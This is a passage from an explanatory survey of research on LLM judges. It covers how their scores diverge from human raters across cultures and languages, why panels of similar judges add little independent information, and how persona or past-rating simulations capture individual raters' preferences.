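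A detection score of 0.615 is still low. Given one pair that strongly divides people and one they agree on, the model picks out the divisive pair about 62 times in 100. That may be enough to decide which pairs people should review first, but a developer who automatically excluded every flagged pair from training would lose many that people agree on. Larger models may do better, since this one was small even by 2024 standards.

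### Finding divisive prompts in a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also used the detector from the last row of the table to examine WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores chatbots on requests from real users. They applied it to the answers of five top-ranked chatbots and counted a prompt as divisive if the detector predicted that the answers to it would receive many of the lowest and highest scores. They then read the 50 most divisive prompts, about 5% of the benchmark.

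For 21 of the 50 prompts, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred the answer that complied. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, a chatbot had asked the user for clarification, and the judge preferred a different answer in five of the six. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with the judge's preferences in the earlier tests.

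The researchers recommend that makers of general benchmarks remove divisive prompts or examine them separately. Removing them would stop a judge from penalising a chatbot for a defensible policy on refusals, and a chatbot's position on the leaderboard would no longer depend on how it handles divisive requests. Scoring them separately keeps those requests, but someone has to decide what counts as a good answer, or report how different groups of people would rate each answer.

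## Judging across cultures

Researchers who want to know how different groups would rate an answer often start by comparing nationalities or cultures. For *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), Ochieng, Ali and colleagues asked 19 people from five African communities to rate illustrated stories that AI models had written about living with diabetes in those communities. One story described umxhentso, a traditional Xhosa dance, as a food. Another showed someone wearing a hat at a hospital appointment, which a Xichangana speaker from Mozambique said nobody there does because it is disrespectful.

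An LLM judge could overrate such stories for three reasons. It may lack a fact, such as what umxhentso is. It may lack knowledge of a norm, such as the one about hats. Or it may describe the norm correctly when asked but not apply it when scoring the story. More text from Mozambique might help with the first two problems, but it wouldn't settle how many points a story should lose for breaking the norm about hats.

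Ochieng and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.5, score the same 199 stories from 0 to 100. For stories about the Luo of western Kenya, the judges' scores correlated with the raters' averages at 0.82 to 0.89. For the AmaXhosa of South Africa, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.40, too weak to rule out chance with about 40 stories and a strict statistical threshold. Raters gave the Xichangana stories 24.5 on average, and the judges scored them 35 to 45 points higher. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error, so Ochieng and colleagues recommend checking both the correlation and the level of a judge's scores in each community before relying on that judge.

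### Errors that native speakers notice

*JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges can find cultural and linguistic errors in long answers. It contains 1,050 answers to everyday requests for stories, ideas and advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two language models marked the faulty passages in each answer, and the native speakers then checked the marks. In total, 44 native speakers took part, and 7,470 errors passed the check.

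The researchers distinguish "thin" errors, which are easy to verify, from "thick" ones, which require interpretation. A story set in Bangladesh put its character in a coffee shop, where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. A story set in Indonesia treated jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Neither story contains a false statement, and a reader from elsewhere would probably not notice anything wrong.

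The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the recorded errors, and 46% of the passages it marked matched a recorded error. The F1 score, the usual way to combine these two figures, is twice their product divided by their sum. The judge scored 0.51 out of a possible 1. The table shows how many errors of each kind the six strongest judges found.

| Kind of error | Share found, worst to best judge |
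|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes (thin) | 36–72% |
| False facts about a culture (thin) | 38–69% |
| Wrong connotation, as with jasmine (thick) | 25–55% |
| Concept too broad or too narrow (thick) | 28–47% |
| Essential cultural context missing (thick) | 19–31% |

Missing cultural context may be the hardest flaw to find because there is no faulty phrase to notice. Ochieng's raters often complained about it, and one described "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

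Adding definitions and examples of each kind of error to the prompt helped a little. The open model Gemma 4 found 39% of the errors instead of 34%, but it also raised more false alarms, so its F1 score rose only from 0.43 to 0.44.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 helped to find the errors, so these figures may favour newer models from the same companies. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had found themselves. *JuICE* kept an error only if every native speaker who checked it agreed, which makes the test more reliable but removes the passages on which native speakers disagree. Some of the judges' false alarms may be passages that other Koreans or Indonesians would object to, especially since most raters came from universities.

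### One criterion in six languages

A developer could instead ask judges directly whether an answer is culturally sensitive. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models this question and five other questions about safety, helpfulness, refusal, warnings and explanations. The models judged the same answers in English and in French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu translations.

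One set of answers was to 56 requests involving violence, crime or similar harms. The judges agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 to 0.93 depending on the language. On cultural sensitivity, alpha was between −0.04 and 0.03, which is no better than chance. In a larger set, which dealt with advice in fields such as finance and with automated decisions about people, alpha for cultural sensitivity was 0.10 to 0.25, and agreement on safety was even lower.

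Part of the problem was that the question about cultural sensitivity was unclear. When the researchers read one judge's explanations in English and Hindi, they found that it sometimes looked for any mention of cultural details and sometimes for discrimination or stereotypes. Many answers to the violent requests were also refusals or standard disclaimers, and it is hard to say what would make a refusal to help with a crime culturally sensitive.

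Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their results do not show which judge was right. Most of their judges were also small or fairly old models. Even so, a developer could change a chatbot's cultural sensitivity score just by changing the judge.

### Countries and the people in them

Most large studies of norms sort people by country, because international surveys do. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two such surveys into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. They put the questions to a model made by Anthropic and compared the probability it gave each option with the share of people in each country who had chosen it. This is indirect evidence about judges, since the model gave opinions rather than scoring answers.

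The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But they could differ greatly even from those of the most similar country. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

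The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. This brought the model's answers closer to that country's overall, but sometimes produced a stereotype. About 31% of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when answering for a Russian. It gave "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians chose, only 0.5%. A model that judged for Russian users in this way would mark down answers that conflict with a view fewer than a third of Russians hold. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of speakers of these languages.

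Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that national averages hide disagreement within a country, but knowing someone's country is still somewhat informative. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) analyzed survey data from 59 countries and found larger differences between countries than between groups defined by gender, age, education or income. On a measure where 0 means identical answers, the average difference was 0.48 between countries and 0.21 to 0.29 between the other groups. Country is therefore probably the most useful of these facts for a developer who can know only one about a user. But the measure compares whole groups, so it does not show how well a country's answers predict those of an individual resident.

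Jian and colleagues also found that nine older open models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, imitated survey answers more accurately for people in richer and more technologically advanced countries. National norms also change, and models don't always reflect the changes. *ChronoCulture*, a test from October 2026, includes a question about how important religion is in people's lives. The paper reports that Llama 3.3 underestimated the change in the United States, predicted none in Australia, where there had been some, and got the direction wrong in India.

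Models can misrepresent a country without exaggerating. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portrayals of different countries were very similar and close to the middle of nearly every scale, unlike the real survey values.

Newer research separates what a model can predict about a country from how it answers people who live there. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 survey questions with three kinds of prompt. In the first, the user mentions being from a country. The second, called a persona prompt, tells the model to answer as if it were from that country. The third asks the model to predict how someone from that country would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models' answers to the survey results, on a scale where the maximum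 distance is 1.

| Model | User mentions country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4 came closer to a country's survey results when asked to predict them than when a user simply mentioned the country. Mentioning a country moved its answers by 0.17 on average from its default English ones, but hardly any closer to that country's results. A closer match may not be desirable, since a user who mentions being from Egypt has not asked for an Egyptian opinion. Still, the better predictions suggest that a judge can contain information about a norm that its scores don't reflect. The gains were small relative to the initial distance of about 0.34 between GPT-5.4's answers and the survey results. They were largest on religion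 and weak on trust in institutions, and Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models track widely recognised differences between countries more easily than subtle ones.

Small effects of this kind may also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and reversed the order of the options, or asked models to answer with a number instead of words. These trivial changes often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Results from a single survey format are therefore weak evidence that a model shares any country's values.

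### Two panels and the same pictures

Lee and colleagues studied scores directly with VOIR DIRE, a benchmark of 626 images, half American and half Chinese. The images show food, fashion and architecture in matched pairs, such as an American and a Chinese celebratory meal, and each comes with a question that calls for an opinion. The researchers looked for subjects on which the two cultures differ. Convenience-store food, for instance, has a poor reputation in the United States, but people in mainland China regard it as fresh and reliable.

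Five US raters and five Chinese raters answered every question on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement within each panel, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86 for the US raters and 0.74 for the Chinese raters. The correlation between the two panels' ratings was −0.12, so one panel's ratings barely predicted the other's. The panels' ratings differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 for Chinese food.

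Both panels recognised what they were looking at and gave the images nearly the same placements on a scale from Chinese to American. Unlike the experts and crowdworkers who rated SummEval's news summaries, the two panels followed the same procedure, so procedure can't explain why they disagreed. The result fits the earlier test for reasonable disagreement, in which people agree within groups but not between them. However, it doesn't measure how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general, because the researchers chose questions they expected to be divisive. Even so, both panels gave high ratings or both gave low ones to 266 of the images.

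The judges were three models from US companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese companies (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). Each rated every image under ten different prompts. The table shows how far their ratings were from each panel's, in points on the five-point scale.

| Images | Average error against US raters | Average error against Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
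| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The judges rarely give low scores, which explains much of the difference in the top row that makes their tastes seem Chinese. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. The US panel rated 213 of the images 2 or lower, and the judges rated those images that low only 10% to 24% of the time.

This can look like a cultural preference even when a judge gives every image a 4. Suppose US raters give a Chinese dish a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 4. The judge's errors are 2 and 0, so it seems to match the Chinese raters' preferences. Now suppose US raters give an American dish a 4 and Chinese raters give it a 3. The errors are 0 and 1, so the judge seems to match the US raters' preferences. Over both dishes, its average error is 1 against the US raters and 0.5 against the Chinese raters, although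 its scores don't depend on the images.

In the real ratings, US raters scored the American images an average of 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, while Chinese raters scored the American images only 0.85 points lower. The judges' average scores for the two sets differed by only 0.16 points. Their scores were closer to those of whichever panel was more generous, and the Chinese panel was more generous about the images that divided people most. With a different set of images, the same judges could have seemed to lean towards the United States.

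### Personas and examples

Lee and colleagues argue that judges also default to one culture's norms, a failure that remains after allowing for the missing low scores. They measured this on a scale where −1 is the Chinese panel's rating and +1 is the US panel's. On Chinese images, the judges averaged −0.35. When they were prompted to respond as a typical American, the average rose only to −0.20, and only Llama 4 Scout ended up closer to the US panel's rating.

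The persona prompts had some effect. When the persona matched the culture of the image, the judges' average error against that culture's raters was 0.81, compared with 1.09 when it did not. Nearly all the effect came from the words "American" or "Chinese". Adding an age and favourite social media sites made almost no difference, nor did writing the prompt in Chinese.

The remaining tilt may not be a separate failure. Even under the most effective American persona, the judges gave a 1 or a 2 to only 22% to 27% of the images that the US panel had rated that low. This continued tendency to avoid low scores could account for much of the remaining tilt.

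The researchers' argument that the American view of Chinese things is harder to reproduce has a similar weakness, because the result reverses when the errors are measured relative to the gap between the panels. With the model and prompt that came closest to each panel, the error was 1.26 against US raters on Chinese images and 0.96 against Chinese raters on American images. But the panels were 2.16 points apart on Chinese images and 1.38 points apart on American ones, so the errors were 58% and 70% of those gaps. The evidence that judges are too generous is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prefer Chinese norms.

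The researchers also tried showing each judge five rated images first, one for every score from 1 to 5. The share of 1s and 2s on Chinese images stayed at 11% to 13%, even though the examples included both scores, and the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The tilt grew slightly, to between −0.40 and −0.44. The results were nearly the same whether the example ratings came from US or Chinese raters, so the examples seem to have conveyed little about either panel's taste, perhaps because five images are too few.

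A judge model's country of origin also mattered little. On Chinese images, models from both US and Chinese companies were closer to the Chinese panel, and the Chinese companies' models were only slightly more so.

VOIR DIRE's main weakness is that it had only ten raters. All were aged 24 to 30, knew both cultures well and were recruited through university social media groups. People who know only one of the cultures would probably disagree more. Five of these raters can't represent a country, and the persona prompts have a related problem because they depend on there being a typical American to imitate.

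The images were also AI-generated, which kept lighting and composition similar within each pair. The researchers repeated the test with 30 pairs of real photographs. The panels' ratings were again almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06, but the judges' lean towards Chinese raters on Chinese images was less than half its size on the matching generated images.

### Separate figures for each panel

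Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers report a judge's agreement with each panel separately. In their example, a judge has a correlation of 0.50 with US raters and 0.10 with Chinese raters. The average, 0.30, would make it look mediocre for everybody, but the separate figures show that it is of some use to a company with American customers and almost none to one with Chinese customers.

Separate figures can still mislead, because anyone who saw only the errors of 1.37 and 1.03 would conclude that the judges share Chinese tastes. Researchers can guard against this by publishing the same two figures for an imaginary judge that gives every item a 4. If a real judge shows the same lean as the imaginary one, that lean is not evidence of a cultural preference. Researchers should also report how well the raters on each panel agree with one another. The Xichangana raters agreed that the stories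 about their community were poor but not about which were worse, so no judge could have matched their ranking closely.

Someone also has to choose the panels. Ochieng and colleagues point out that views within one community may vary with age, region, religion, class and whether people live in a town or a village. Having a panel for every combination would take far more than 19 people, and if each panel has fewer raters, one unusual rater can change the result.

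A developer often needs a single number, for example to choose one judge. Suppose judge A has an average error of 0.6 against US raters and 1.4 against Chinese raters, while judge B has an error of 1.0 against both. If the two groups count equally, both judges average 1.0. If three-quarters of the users are American and the developer weights the errors accordingly, A is better, with an error of 0.8 to B's 1.0. If the developer wants to protect whichever group fares worse, B is better. Reporting results by panel makes this choice visible but doesn't settle how much weight each group should get.

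The same difficulty arises when a judge's scores become rewards in training. If a US panel gives an answer a 2 and a Chinese panel gives it a 4, the average reward of 3 matches neither. A company could train a separate model for each market, using a judge that fits the local panel. It would then assume that customers in Shanghai share the Chinese panel's tastes, and many may not.

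## Panels of models and simulated people

A team that wants several points of view can build a panel of judges from different language models, or prompt one model to imitate different people. Either option costs far less than hiring human raters. But extra judges only help if they differ from one another, and even then they may not differ in the ways people do.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter picks the right one with probability p, and the voters make their mistakes independently. If p is above one half, a majority vote is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. With three voters and p = 0.7, the majority is right with probability

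0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

where the first term covers all three being right and the second covers exactly two. With nine voters, the figure is 90%. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the result worse. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time reach the right verdict only 35% of the time.

Pat Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere argued for panels of LLM judges in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Across six datasets, their panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. It was also less biased towards its own members' answers.

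Condorcet's argument assumes there is a right answer. If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A as a matter of taste, the other 40 are not making an error that a majority vote could correct. A panel whose confidence in A keeps rising above 60% represents these people less and less accurately. Even where there is a right answer, the argument fails if the voters tend to make the same mistakes.

### Nine judges and two votes

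Suppose n judges score an answer. Each judge's error has variance σ² (sigma squared), and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ (rho). Then

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding judges shrinks the part divided by n, but the part they share, σ²ρ, stays the same. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

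effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, five judges are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. An unlimited number would be worth 1/0.6, or 1.7.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine judges from seven model families. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three parts of ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled every item, and Kohli counted any label that differed from the human majority as an error. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.33 to 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. On the hardest part, all nine were wrong about 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

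On that part, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two parts, the best judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Kohli reconciles this with the 2024 result by pointing out that a panel easily beats an average judge, because averaging cancels individual quirks, but the best judge is harder to beat. Finding the best judge requires human labels, however, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for a team that has none.

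Using judges from different companies helped surprisingly little. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation on the hardest part from 0.39 to 0.46. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely improved the result. Kohli also cites a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 language models, in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

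Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. If 55 people choose "neutral" and 45 choose "contradiction", nine judges that all choose "contradiction" are all counted as wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, so contested labels can't explain most of the correlation.

The formula also leaves out any constant error that all the judges share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of three models scored other models' diagnoses of hospital patients. The jurors' scores agreed closely with one another but were consistently stricter than those of medical expert panels. Adding a fourth, equally strict juror would not have made the average more lenient, so the researchers instead calibrated the jury with 300 scores from the expert panels.

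### How many people a panel is worth

A panel's votes could still help show how people's answers are divided. If 60% of people choose A, perhaps about 60% of the judges will too. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this with 32 judges on ChaosNLI. For each item, they summed the squared differences between the share of judges and the share of people choosing each label. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would give the same average error.

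Take an item that splits people 60 to 40. The expected error from asking one random person is

1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48

and from asking m people it is 0.48/m. If all 32 judges choose A, their error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. Since 0.48/0.32 is 1.5, the unanimous panel describes the split about as well as one and a half people would.

On the three parts of ChaosNLI, the 32 judges were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Li and colleagues estimate that unlimited similar judges would be worth 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A partly different set of 32 judges, which they used to rate the toxicity of 1,000 online comments, was worth 1.5 people. Lail asked a single newer model to forecast how people would split on ChaosNLI, and it was worth about five people. The two studies measured this differently, but asking one model how people will divide may well be more informative than counting 32 models' votes.

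Replacing some of the most accurate judges with weaker ones can improve a panel, because the weaker judges make different mistakes. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. In every case they found a panel whose majority vote was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and whose errors were clearly more varied. The judges they removed had ranked among the best six individually, and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower. A search through many possible panels will tend to pick panels that did well by chance, so a developer should check the chosen panel on new items.

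A more varied panel of models does not necessarily match people more closely. Adding a judge that makes unusual mistakes can make the panel's errors more varied while moving its votes further from how people's votes are split.

### Agreement in eight languages

Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied this with a total of 42 judges across two collections of answers in Indian languages. Fifteen were ordinary language models, and 27 were versions the researchers had adapted through training, examples or calibration.

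The clearest comparison involves only five of the judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They scored 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages, among them Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. Three people also rated every answer. The table shows the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between one judge and one person.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
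|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. If judges and people all measured the same quality imperfectly, with unrelated errors, agreement between the two groups would be about √(0.356 × 0.357), or 0.36. It was 0.207, which suggests that the judges were partly responding to something else they had in common. For task quality, the same calculation gives 0.50, which is much closer to the actual 0.418.

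The gap also varied by language. Across the criteria, the judges' agreement with one another exceeded their agreement with people by 0.227 in Bengali and by only 0.005 in Telugu. Some languages had as few as 60 answers, so these figures are rough.

### Scores as arrows

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the gap as an angle. Take a judge's scores for 1,182 answers and subtract the judge's average from each. The resulting list of numbers defines an arrow in a space with 1,182 dimensions, just as a list of two numbers defines an arrow on a sheet of paper. A person's ratings define another arrow, and the cosine of the angle between the two is their correlation. A correlation of 1 gives 0°, a correlation of 0.5 gives 60°, and no correlation gives 90°. (The researchers ignore the sign, so 90° is the maximum.)

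The length of an arrow depends on how widely the scores are spread. Doubling every score's distance from the average doubles the arrow's length without changing its direction. The arrow for a judge whose scores all fall between 3 and 4 can therefore point in the same direction as the arrow for a person who uses the whole scale.

For a matched human baseline, the team compared both the judges and the third person with the average of the other two people's ratings. Smaller angles are better.

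| Criterion | One judge | Five judges averaged | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° |
| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 56.4° |

Averaging brought the judges closer to people on every criterion. On task quality, even two judges did better than one person. On the other two criteria, Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of these judges would catch up, but this depends on how they extended the trend. They assumed that the benefit of each extra judge keeps shrinking by a constant factor. If each judge has a correlation of r with the target and ρ with every other judge, then

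correlation of the average with the target = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and the benefit shrinks more slowly than that. For hallucinations, this formula gives 65.2° for five judges, very close to the actual 65.5°, and it implies that eight such judges would match one person. For linguistic acceptability, the limit is so close to 64.4° that the published figures don't settle the matter.

Matching one person is a low standard for a panel. By the same formula, the average of five people would be at about 51° on hallucinations, well ahead of the five judges. Adding judges mostly cancels out their individual errors but leaves the tendency they share.

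### What training changed

The researchers also trained three open models on human ratings of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Before training, the models' scores were about a third as spread out as people's ratings. Afterwards, they were slightly more spread out than people's. The average angle hardly changed, from 87.7° to 87.1°.

To see why, the team divided the change in each model's scores into three parts. One part spread the original scores further apart without changing their order, so that answers slightly above average now scored far above it. Another moved the scores towards people's ratings, but never made up more than 3.5% of the change. The third part, which was most of the change, rearranged the scores in ways unrelated to the original scores or people's ratings. A likely explanation is that it is easier to learn how often people give each score than which answers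 deserve it.

This result may make training look less useful than it was. The angle combines four criteria and reflects the direction in which the model and people differ most, so it can stay large while agreement improves in other directions. The models' average correlation with people rose from 0.08 to 0.13, and one model reached 0.18 when it also saw examples of human ratings while judging, but these correlations are still very weak. The dataset merges the ratings of 15 people without recording who gave which, so nobody can say how much better a person would have done.

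Having three raters per answer limits the main comparison too. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated how many separate patterns the three people's ratings contained, a number between 1 and 3. It was about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the other criteria, and they suggest using it to predict where judges will do badly. For raters with similar spreads, however, the number follows from their correlations:

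number of patterns = 3 / (1 + 2 × average squared correlation)

Correlations of 0.47 and 0.36 give values of 2.1 and 2.4 on this measure. It therefore adds little to the finding that people agreed less on those criteria, and it can't distinguish three people with different standards from three people who rated carelessly. Three raters are also too few to show whether speakers of a language fall into groups with different views.

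### A vote on where to put an advertisement

Judges can also disagree with one another and still share a preference that people don't have. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared chatbot responses that differed only in the position of an advertisement. The ad came at the front of the answer, early in it, late in it or at the end, and in half of the comparisons it was labeled "sponsored". People answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall, for a total of 18,576 judgments.

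Eight leading models answered the same questions. Agreement between pairs of models was modest, with an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.4. The models matched people's choices (A, B or tie) 44% to 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of cases on average.

Much of this disagreement is the kind of individual error that a vote should reduce. But a majority vote can't correct a preference that nearly all the judges share, and these judges strongly preferred advertisements at the end of the answer. People liked unlabelled advertisements best late in the answer and labelled ones best at the end. Every judge preferred the end in both conditions, with one exception in the unlabelled condition. Ai and colleagues express these preferences as shares that add up to 1 across the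 four positions. For labelled advertisements, the end's share was 0.36 for people and 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on some of the human judgments. Its accuracy on other conversations rose from 40% to 51% with labels and from 37% to 56% without them. The majority vote of the eight leading models was significantly less accurate in both conditions. This shows that the human ratings contained information that the eight much larger models together did not supply, and that training can bring a judge's choices closer to people's, at least on a narrow task. It doesn't show that the small model is a better judge in general, because that model had seen how people answered this particular set of questions.

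### Judges with different characters

Some judges have distinct and stable habits. *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) found that each judge was self-consistent, but that judges disagreed with one another. Developers can also create such differences on purpose. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories. The models only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family.

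*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that the positions a model tended to endorse affected how it scored arguments. Judges scored a bare assertion for their own side higher than a well-made argument for the other side. Researchers could reproduce the bias by training a model on a fictional character.

A team could easily use such training to build a panel that disagrees as often as people do, but the panel might disagree about different answers. For example, a panel with one stern, one generous and one whimsical judge might split on 40% of answers, and people might split on 40% too, but not the same ones. To represent people, the characters would have to reflect views that people hold, in roughly the same proportions, which the team would need to find by asking people.

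### Simulated jurors

The alternative is to imitate real raters. Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed an influential version in *Jury Learning* (2022), before chatbots were commonly used as judges. They trained a model to predict how each individual rater in a large dataset would label the toxicity of a comment. A developer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom half belong to groups that online abuse often targets. The system picks raters who fit, predicts each one's label and combines the predictions into a verdict. The developer can also see which jurors would dissent. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed.

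Jury Learning requires many ratings from identifiable people. A cheaper method is to describe someone in a prompt, for instance as a 35-year-old nurse from Ohio, and ask the language model to judge as that person would. Persona prompts based on nationality had only a limited effect on model judges, and more detailed descriptions may do little better, since age, gender and education often predict people's ratings poorly.

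A persona description also leaves out the differences among the people who fit it. Suppose 60% of nurses in Ohio prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. If the model predicts that such a nurse would probably prefer A, a hundred copies of the persona will all vote for A. Randomness in the model's output may produce a few votes for B, but not necessarily 40.

### Imitating a rater from past ratings

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaJudge*, replaced the description with a record of the person's own decisions. They recruited 32 trained raters, who made 4,200 judgments about pairs of chatbot answers, half on which answer was more helpful and half on which was less harmful. Raters could choose A, B or "neutral". The software recorded what the raters clicked and how long they looked at each part. Afterwards, the raters watched a replay and explained their decisions aloud.

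To simulate a rater, the researchers gave a language model between one and eight of that person's past judgments, sometimes with the explanations or the click data, and then a new pair of answers. The model first predicted whether the person would have a preference and then, if so, which answer they would choose. The researchers tested the model on 60 judgments per rater and task, none of which had served as examples.

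| Method | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary judge, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Simulated raters, average of all set-ups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Simulated raters, recommended set-up | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The recommended set-up used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight past judgments and the rater's explanations. It was 9.9 percentage points more accurate on harmlessness than the same model without examples, and 5.8 points more accurate on helpfulness. The 9.9-point gain was the best result from 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information, so part of it is probably luck. The average gains across all combinations were 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

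The spoken explanations helped most, while the click data usually made the predictions worse. Examples from the person being predicted also worked better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the model was learning about the individual as well as the task.

The simulations were not significantly more accurate than always guessing each person's most frequent choice, such as "neutral" for a rater who chose it more often than A or B. That guess is useless for comparing chatbots because it ignores their answers, but the similar accuracy shows how little of each person's judgment the simulations captured.

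The most important cases for representing disagreement are those in which a rater departed from the majority, which happened on 20% to 23% of items. The simulations predicted the rater's choice in 36% to 37% of these cases, only slightly better than random guessing among three options, which would get a third right. He, Qi and colleagues point out that a judge that always predicts the majority choice would get none right.

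Raters who often disagreed with the others were also generally harder to simulate, as were those who often chose "neutral" on helpfulness. So the method works best for people whose preferences a pooled label already reflects fairly well. Newer models may do better, since all four in the study were old by the time it appeared. The study did not ask raters to repeat their judgments, so it is unclear how much higher the accuracy could go. In the earlier repeat test with pairs of chatbot answers, people made the same choice only 68% of the time.

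### What a simulated rater adds

A simulation contains no information about a person beyond the ratings, explanations and other facts that the developer put in. It uses these to guess how the person would judge cases they never saw. From someone's ratings of 40 answers, it can predict their ratings of another 10,000, which is more than they could rate themselves. The developer can then look for answers that this person would probably dislike. If the simulation predicts an objection that nobody expected, the developer can ask the real person about it.

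The model's guesses are least reliable on topics the person's answers don't cover, which is where they would be most informative. If none of the 40 answers was about disciplining pets, the model has to rely on what it has learned about people in general. It will do this in much the same way for every simulated rater, so a panel of simulated people can make correlated errors, as a panel of identical judges would.

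These errors can shrink a minority. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A and 40 prefer B, and the simulations are right about 80% of the people who prefer A and half of those who prefer B. They will predict 48 + 20 = 68 votes for A and 32 for B. Simulating a thousand people with the same method would still give 68% for A, but the figure would look more precise.

Real ratings can correct a total like this one. Suppose simulated raters choose A in 68% of 10,000 comparisons. Real people then rate a random 500 of them, and choose A eight percentage points less often than their simulations did on the same 500. Subtracting those eight points from 68% gives an estimate of 60%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, corrects the average but not the individual predictions. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no correction method can reduce the number of human labels required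 by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

### Prediction and having a say

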